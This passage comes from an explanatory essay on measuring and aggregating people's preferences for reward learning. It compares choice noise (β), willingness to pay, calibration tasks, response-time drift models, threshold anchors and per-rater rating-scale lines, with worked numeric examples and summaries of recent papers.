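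*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Rachel Freedman, 2026) applies a similar method to language models. It represents each annotator's reward as a weighted combination of a few shared reward functions, so a new annotator needs to answer only a few questions. When a user asks something, the language model generates several candidate answers, a jury of annotators' reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The length of an annotator's weight vector plays the role of β and doesn't affect how their reward model ranks the answers.

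She tested the method on simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose weights on six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and purity, she set by hand. The fitted models ordered 86% to 91% of pairs of answers correctly, depending on the century. A reversed pair counts fully on the ballot even if the fitted rewards are almost equal, so rankings don't solve the problem of small samples. The paper's bound on how far the jury can drift from the population includes a separate term for this estimation error.

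The voting rule also matters. Freedman compared four rules, including the Borda count and instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes. The four rules agreed in seven of nine cases when all jurors came from the same century, but on only one of three questions when the jury mixed centuries. She prefers instant-runoff voting because adding a near-copy of an answer doesn't change the result, and language models often generate near-copies.

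Rankings discard more information than rescaling does. Suppose two people have rescaled rewards of 1 for A, 0.9 for C and 0 for B, while a third has 0 for A, 0.9 for C and 1 for B. The totals are 2 for A, 2.7 for C and 1 for B, so C, which everyone likes, wins. Under a Borda count that gives two points for first place and one for second, A wins with 4 points to C's 3. The ballots would be the same if everyone disliked C nearly as much as their last choice.

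### Converting rewards into money

If the options have prices, the analyst can divide each person's fitted reward by how much that person minds paying. *Utility in WTP space* (Scarpa, Thiene and Train, 2006) does this in a model where people choose destinations by their features and travel costs. A person's noise changes the fitted benefit of a feature and the fitted cost of a euro by the same factor, so dividing the benefit by the cost cancels that factor and gives the person's willingness to pay for the feature.

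Suppose Lia and Max each gain 2 units of reward from a mountain hut, but Max is richer and minds losing a euro less:

| Hiker | β | Fitted benefit of hut | Fitted cost of one euro | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lia | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | €20 |
| Lia, if she chooses more consistently | 3 | 6 | 0.3 | €20 |
| Max | 1 | 2 | 0.02 | €100 |

Lia's consistency no longer matters. But if an analyst assumes for convenience that a euro has the same fitted cost for everyone, her estimated willingness to pay depends on β again. With that cost fixed at 0.1, it would appear to rise from €20 to €60 when she chooses more consistently. Scarpa and colleagues warn against this error and credit the point to earlier work by the economists Kenneth Train and Melvyn Weeks.

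When the cost is allowed to vary, a fitted cost close to zero produces an enormous money value. If estimation error reduced Max's fitted cost from 0.02 to 0.001, he would appear willing to pay €2,000 for the hut. Train and Weeks (2005), in *Discrete Choice Models in Preference Space and Willingness-to-Pay Space*, estimated the distribution of willingness to pay directly instead of dividing by the cost afterwards. The money values became more reasonable, but the model fitted the data less well. Scarpa and colleagues found that direct estimation improved both the fit and the money values in data from 858 members of the Italian Alpine Club, who reported 9,221 trips to 18 mountain areas.

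Adding money values has its own bias. If $m_i$ is how much one euro matters to person *i*, the total is

$$\sum_i \frac{R_i}{m_i}$$

so people to whom money matters less have more influence. Suppose a club can build one hut, and four hikers like Lia want it in one valley while Max wants it in another. The money values favour Max's valley by €100 to €80, though the hut would bring 8 units of reward to the other valley and only 2 to his. Multiplying each person's money value by $m_i$ would correct the total, but the choices reveal only $\beta_i m_i$. To recover $m_i$, the analyst would again need to know β.

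## Further evidence that can separate noise from reward size

An analyst can't determine β from the choices used to fit a person's rewards, but can determine it from other evidence about the same person. The analyst can set a task with known payoffs, time the person's decisions, or ask them to judge one option at a time. Each method removes β from one person's estimate, but the analyst can use it to compare two people only if something else is the same for everyone.

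### Tasks with known rewards

When an experimenter sets the payoffs, β is the only unknown in the Boltzmann formula, so a person's choices determine it. Suppose Carla and Dev play a game in which one option is worth a point more than the other. Carla picks the better option 95% of the time and Dev picks it 80% of the time. Their log-odds are 2.94 and 1.39, which the analyst takes as their β's. Their fitted differences for the Saturday outing are also 2.94 and 1.39, so dividing each by that person's β gives 1 for both. The analyst concludes that they care equally about where they go.

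This conclusion requires a point to matter equally to both players. If $m_i$ is how much one point matters to person *i*, the game reveals $\beta_i m_i$, not $\beta_i$, and the division gives

$$\frac{\beta_i R_i}{\beta_i m_i} = \frac{R_i}{m_i}$$

The result has the same form as willingness to pay, with points instead of euros, and it has the same bias. People who care less about points get more weight:

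| Person | Picks the option worth a point more | Apparent β | Fitted difference for the outing | After division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 95% | 2.94 | 2.94 | 1 |
| Dev | 80% | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1 |
| Dev, if points matter half as much to him | 67% | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2 |

In the last row, Dev likes the park as much as before and is less interested in the game, but his preference for the park now counts double.

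Questions with a right answer, such as which of two places closes first, don't by themselves separate noise from reward size. Accuracy depends on what people know as well as how carefully they answer, and the analyst still has to assume that everyone cares equally about being right.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) calibrated β with known rewards in a study of seven people. Participants worked with a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, and each of five reward functions gave values to four colours. For each function, every participant demonstrated a good route five times and answered five comparisons between routes. To infer one of the reward functions, the researchers first estimated β from the same person's feedback on the other four.

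The researchers made demonstrations hard to give by making the controls slippery. The fitted β then led to better inferred rewards from demonstrations than the default value of 1. The fitted β made little difference for comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly. The benefit was largest when the algorithm could choose which type of feedback to request, because it could also use the β for each type to decide which questions were worth asking.

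The study doesn't test whether calibration recovers how much people care. Participants acted on values the researchers had assigned, and every reward function had the same overall size. A better β could therefore improve only the estimate of which colours were worth more than others.

Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low when β is uncertain, because an algorithm that overestimates β treats mistakes as strong evidence about what the person wants. This advice would also be risky if the analyst adds up rewards across people. The analyst divides by β to get the size of a reward, so a β that is too low makes the reward too large. If the analyst underestimates β only for the people whose calibration data are poor, those people gain weight in the sum.

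The method also assumes that β stays the same from the calibration task to the real decision. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to simulated people with known biases under many reward functions. For short-sighted people, who give too little weight to later rewards, the fitted β hardly changed across reward functions. For people who were too optimistic about what would happen, it varied much more, so a β measured on one task would poorly predict their β on another.

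Real tasks differ in more than their payoffs. The Chilean fishers' β was 2.7 times as high when they picked the most important reason on a list as when they picked the least important. If Dev's β were 2.7 times as high in the game as in his choice of outings, dividing by it would make his preference for the park look 2.7 times too small. Ghosal and colleagues regard measuring β in practice as an open problem, and they note that their own experiments assume a researcher can "incept" a reward function into someone's head.

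### What response times add

People tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. In *Time Will Tell* (2021), Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer showed that response times can reveal preferences that choices alone can't. Suppose Ben prefers tomato soup by 1 unit on 80% of days and lentil by 5 units on the other 20%. He usually chooses tomato, but lentil is better for him by 0.2 units on average. If he chooses lentil quickly and tomato slowly, an analyst has reason to suspect that lentil is better for him on average.

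The inference compares Ben's quick choices with his own slow ones, so the analyst needs to assume only that he decides faster when he feels more strongly. But unless the analyst also knows how much faster, they can't tell how much Ben cares compared with Ana. They could multiply all his rewards by ten, assume he takes as long over a difference of 10 as they previously assumed for a difference of 1, and predict the same choices at the same speeds.

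The drift-diffusion model, which is standard in psychology, is more specific about speed. It describes a person who gathers evidence about two options until the total reaches a boundary, at *a* for one option or −*a* for the other. The total moves towards the better option's boundary at an average rate *v*, called the drift, with random fluctuations. A higher boundary, which represents more caution, makes decisions slower and more consistent, while a larger drift makes them faster and more consistent.

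*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the log-odds *L* and the mean decision time *T* for a simple version of the model:

$$L = 2av \qquad\qquad T = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

If the drift equals the reward difference, the equation for *L* is the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 2*a*. Choices alone reveal only the product of caution and drift, but the decision time provides a second equation. Since *a* = *L*/(2*v*), we can replace *a* in the equation for *T* and solve for the drift:

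$$v = \sqrt{\frac{L\,\tanh(L/2)}{2T}}$$

The term tanh(*L*/2) is the share of choices that go to the preferred option minus the share that go to the other. For Ana it is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and for Ben it is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

| Person | Log-odds | Mean decision time | Drift | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, if she decides quickly | 2.94 | 1 second | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Ana, if she decides slowly | 2.94 | 4 seconds | 0.58 | 2.56 |
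| Ben | 1.39 | 1 second | 0.64 | 1.07 |

If Ana takes four seconds, we infer half the drift that we would have inferred from a one-second decision and attribute the difference to caution. Her drift is then slightly lower than Ben's, although her log-odds are 2.12 times his. An analyst who added drifts would serve tomato, while one who added fitted rewards would serve lentil.

Drift still isn't a pure measure of how much the soup matters. The formula assumes that the evidence fluctuates by the same amount for everyone. If a person's drift, boundary and fluctuations all doubled, their choices and decision times would stay the same. Two people who care equally may also differ in how quickly they turn a difference between soups into evidence. If $e_i$ is person *i*'s processing efficiency, relative to the fluctuations in their evidence, then

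$$v_i = e_i d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the reward difference. Ana's drift could be twice Ben's because soup matters twice as much to her, or because she can compare soups twice as efficiently. Many of the causes that made β hard to interpret, such as reading in a second language, therefore affect drift too. The one cause that response times remove is a difference in caution.

Response times also include time that people spend on things other than deciding. Before Ana can compare two answers from a language model, she has to read them. If she reads for three seconds and decides in one, an analyst who treats the full four seconds as decision time will estimate a drift of 0.58 instead of 1.15. Slow readers' preferences would then count for less. The 2024 paper similarly warns that using response times could create bias against people who respond slowly.

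### Response times in reward learning

Several recent papers use response times to learn rewards, often so that a system needs fewer questions. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product, so their choices hardly distinguish mild dislike from strong dislike. However, a quick skip suggests stronger dislike than a slow one.

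The researchers code choices as +1 and −1 and divide the average choice by the average decision time, which gives

$$\frac{2p - 1}{T} = \frac{v}{a}$$

where *p* is the probability of choosing the option coded +1. For one person, *a* is a constant, so this ratio ranks options correctly. It also stays finite for someone who never wavers. A person who always picks the same option and takes two seconds gets a value of 0.5, whereas their log-odds are infinite.

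Across people, however, the ratio reverses the original distortion. Log-odds equal drift multiplied by 2*a*, so adding them gives cautious people too much weight, whereas the ratio equals drift divided by *a*, so adding ratios gives them too little. Ana's ratio is 0.90 if she takes one second and 0.23 if she takes four.

The researchers tested the method on three data sets of human choices and response times. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant, then simulated a system with limited time to find that participant's favourite option. Systems that used both choices and response times made fewer errors than systems that used only choices, and including the time people spent taking in the question made little difference. The square-root formula for drift, which the paper traces to earlier work on mobile advertisements, performed less consistently than the simple ratio. The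 formula separates drift from caution, but it contains the log-odds, so it is sensitive to small samples when people are very consistent.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) extends this approach to neural-network reward models. Its training method keeps small errors in the response-time model from biasing the reward. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a proxy for preference strength and cites evidence that they improve predictions of new choices.

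*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model learning from examples in its prompt can't always adapt to new people's rewards if the examples contain only choices. Adding response times removes this obstacle. But the proof sets the boundary at 1/2 for every type of person, which makes the log-odds equal to the drift. It therefore still assumes that β is 1 for everyone, by treating everyone as equally cautious.

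*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* is the most relevant to sums across people, because it estimates a population's average reward from anonymous annotators who may each make only one choice. It multiplies each choice, coded +1 or −1, by a weight that depends on how long the choice took. If researchers know the boundary, they can choose the weights so that the product averages to the person's drift, whatever that drift is. If the boundary is the same for everyone, researchers can estimate it from the fastest responses, since evidence reaches a low boundary sooner than a high one.

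Under these assumptions, an analyst with enough data will find the option with the highest average reward, so the worst-case distortion falls to 1, the best possible value. Gölz and colleagues showed that no method can guarantee this from one choice per person without response times.

The researchers tested the estimator on 13,793 decisions by 98 people, who chose between a payment that day and a larger one up to a year later. With 5,000 anonymous decisions, the estimated reward vector was about 4° from the target, compared with 6° to 7° for standard pooled fitting. But the target was an average of rewards they had fitted to each participant's choices without using response times. That average already gives extra weight to cautious people. The experiment shows that response times help recover the average fitted reward from anonymous data, but not that they correct for differences in choice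 noise.

If people's boundaries differ, the estimate of the common boundary approaches the lowest one in the population. The researchers suggest estimating a separate boundary for each observed group, such as people who used the same annotation interface. If each annotator answers many questions under an identifier, an analyst can instead use the square-root formula to estimate each annotator's boundary. The analyst then no longer needs to assume that annotators are equally cautious, but must still assume that their processing is equally efficient.

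### Judging options against thresholds

When a person compares options, the noise affects only which one they pick. The analyst can get different information by asking whether a single option is good enough, especially by asking about two standards.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, start from the bell-curve model. They treat the utility of each answer as a normally distributed quantity with mean *r* and standard deviation *s*, so the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is

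$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts a value into a probability under the bell curve. Multiplying every *r* and every *s* by the same number leaves this probability unchanged, which is the usual confound. To remove it, they add two labels, or anchors, recording whether an answer's utility is above a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$.

Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the normal quantiles of the shares of judgements above each threshold. A share of 50% has a quantile of 0, and a share of 84% has a quantile of 1. In the model,

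$$r - \tau_1 = s z_1 \qquad\qquad r - \tau_2 = s z_2$$

Subtracting the equation for $\tau_2$ from the equation for $\tau_1$ eliminates *r* and gives the noise. Putting the noise back into either equation then gives the mean:

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2} \qquad\qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1$$

We can apply this to people by asking Ana and Ben on many days whether the tomato soup is at least acceptable and whether it is at least good. The analyst places "acceptable" at 0 and "good" at 1:

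| Person | At least acceptable | At least good | Quantiles | Noise | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 84% | 50% | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 69% | 50% | 0.5, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben, if "good" is at 2 for him | 69% | 50% | 0.5, 0 | 4 | 2 |

If both people mean the same thing by the words, they like the soup equally, and Ben's judgements are twice as noisy. But his answers would be the same if he had a stricter standard for "good" and liked the soup twice as much. The method measures each person's reward in units of the gap between their own two thresholds, so that gap has to be the same for everyone.

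The gap might differ between people. If Ben cares twice as much about soup as Ana does, he may also need twice as large an improvement before he moves from "acceptable" to "good". The method would then hide the difference in how much they care, as rescaling does. Defining the thresholds by an outside event instead, such as "at least as good as an extra half-hour of free time", would bring back the problem with points and money, because half an hour may be worth more to a busy person than to someone with little to do.

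Fang and colleagues set the thresholds at fixed percentiles of scores from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges, rather than collecting threshold judgements from people. They then trained reward models on four data sets in which judges had often disagreed. After training on the smallest set, the anchored models picked the better answer in 78% to 82% of pairs on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 72% for a standard reward model and 73% for a model with adjustable noise but no anchors.

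On another test, though, one of the anchored models scored 58.2%, slightly below the standard model's 59.3%. The anchors still helped to separate reward from noise. They weakened the strong correlation between a model's estimates of the mean and the standard deviation. Using only half of the anchor labels reduced accuracy only slightly.

These results support using the method to compare answers, where a single automated judge can apply the same standard to each one. They don't show that two people would place "good" at the same level. The model also assigns noise to each answer rather than to each person, so a large *s* may mean that annotators disagree about the answer, even if each of them judges it consistently.

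### How people use rating scales

A rating scale with many steps lets people report intensity more directly. If Ana rates lentil at 80 out of 100 and tomato at 50, the difference is 30 points. Random errors scatter her ratings around these values but average out over repeated ratings. A careful rater and an erratic one can therefore have the same average difference, which doesn't happen with fitted rewards.

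Carelessness still reduces the difference if it makes people answer at random. Someone who gives a random number between 0 and 100 on two ratings in five will have averages closer to 50. A true difference of 30 points shrinks to 18, and collecting more ratings of the same kind won't restore it.

Even careful people use scales differently. Some give nearly everything between 60 and 80, while others use the full range. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models these habits with a separate straight line for each rater:

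$$\text{rating} = \text{offset}_i + \text{slope}_i \times \text{shared reward} + \text{error}$$

The shared reward comes from a model trained on everyone's comparisons. The offset is how high the person rates in general, and the slope is how many rating points they add for each extra unit of shared reward. Because estimates from a few ratings are unreliable, the method pulls each person's slope and offset towards the population average. The pull is stronger for people who gave fewer ratings and weaker if raters truly differ a lot.

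Raj tested the method on 1,394 participants in the PRISM data set, who had rated language-model answers from 0 to 100. With one line for everybody, the typical error in predicting new ratings was 25.5 points. Personal lines reduced it to 23.3, an improvement of 8.58%. Fitting each person's line without pulling it towards the average improved it by only 7.02%. The same procedure reduced the error by 9.66% on PluriHarms, a data set of ratings of how harmful content is.

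On PRISM, correcting the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and correcting the slopes as well added about one percentage point to that reduction. Offsets don't affect comparisons of how much people care, because someone who adds 20 points to every rating reports the same difference between two answers. Only the slopes affect those comparisons, and a rater with twice the average slope may either be stretching the scale or really care twice as much about the difference between the answers.

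An analyst who wants to add ratings across people has to choose between these explanations. Dividing each person's ratings by their slope treats every difference in slope as a habit, so it also removes differences in intensity. Leaving the slopes in gives more weight to people who stretch the scale. Raj doesn't need to choose, because he aims to predict each rater's own scores. He finds that the differences in slope on PRISM come mostly from real differences in what raters value, not from errors in their ratings, which makes it less safe to treat the slopes as just habits.

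A small slope can also mean that a rater disagrees with the shared reward. If Ida likes technical answers and the shared reward favours plain ones, her ratings will rise only slightly with that reward, or fall, however strongly she feels. Dividing by a slope near zero would then turn small errors into huge differences.

Demographic information is a poor substitute for lines fitted to each person. Raj checked whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English predicted the slopes and offsets. After correction for multiple tests, only gender still predicted the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. An analyst who adjusted only for how different groups use the scale would miss nearly all the differences between individuals.

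The correction can also fail. It needs at least five ratings per person to beat a single line reliably, and even with enough data it makes the estimates worse for some raters. On ratings of answer coherence, it more than doubled the prediction error with two of the language models Raj tried as the basis for the shared reward. It could harm people with few ratings and genuinely unusual habits most, because it makes them look like the average rater. Raj recommends checking the method's effects on minorities before using it where those effects matter.

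### What can still differ between people

With unlimited data, and if its other assumptions hold, each method determines a person's reward difference multiplied or divided by some other personal quantity:

| Evidence | What it determines for each person | What must be equal between people |
|---|---|---|
| Choices alone | β × reward difference | β |
| Choices and a task with known payoffs | reward difference ÷ value of a point | how much a point matters |
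| Choices and response times | processing efficiency × reward difference | processing efficiency |
| Judgements against two thresholds | reward difference ÷ gap between thresholds | the gap between thresholds |
| Ratings | rating points per unit of reward × reward difference | how people use the scale |

These methods can improve a decision without being perfect. As with β, the remaining quantity changes the result only if it differs between people who want different things, and by enough. In the population where everyone cares equally but a 40% minority has twice the majority's β, adding fitted rewards picks the minority's option. If a method replaced this twofold difference with a 1.2-fold difference, the minority would need more than 45% of the population to win, so the majority's option would correctly be chosen.

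Whether a method makes the differences smaller depends on the people and the task. Paying everyone in euros makes the value of a point depend on each person's wealth. Timing decisions may favour people who know the subject well, and asking for ratings favours those who use extreme numbers. An analyst who expects wealth, knowledge of the subject or use of extreme ratings to be linked to the disputed preference should choose a method that doesn't rely on that quantity.

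Using several methods on the same people can rule out some explanations. Suppose Ana's result is twice Ben's for both ratings and drift. If soup doesn't matter more to her, she must happen to use larger numbers and also process the options more efficiently. Thresholds are a less independent check on ratings, because a person who uses extreme numbers may also be quick to call things good.

Disagreement between the methods can also be informative. Suppose Ana's result is twice Ben's for ratings and drift but equal to his when the analyst measures it in points. She may care twice as much as he does about everything, including points, so that dividing by the value of a point cancels the difference. Or she may care about soup as much as Ben does but spread her ratings more widely and compare soups faster.
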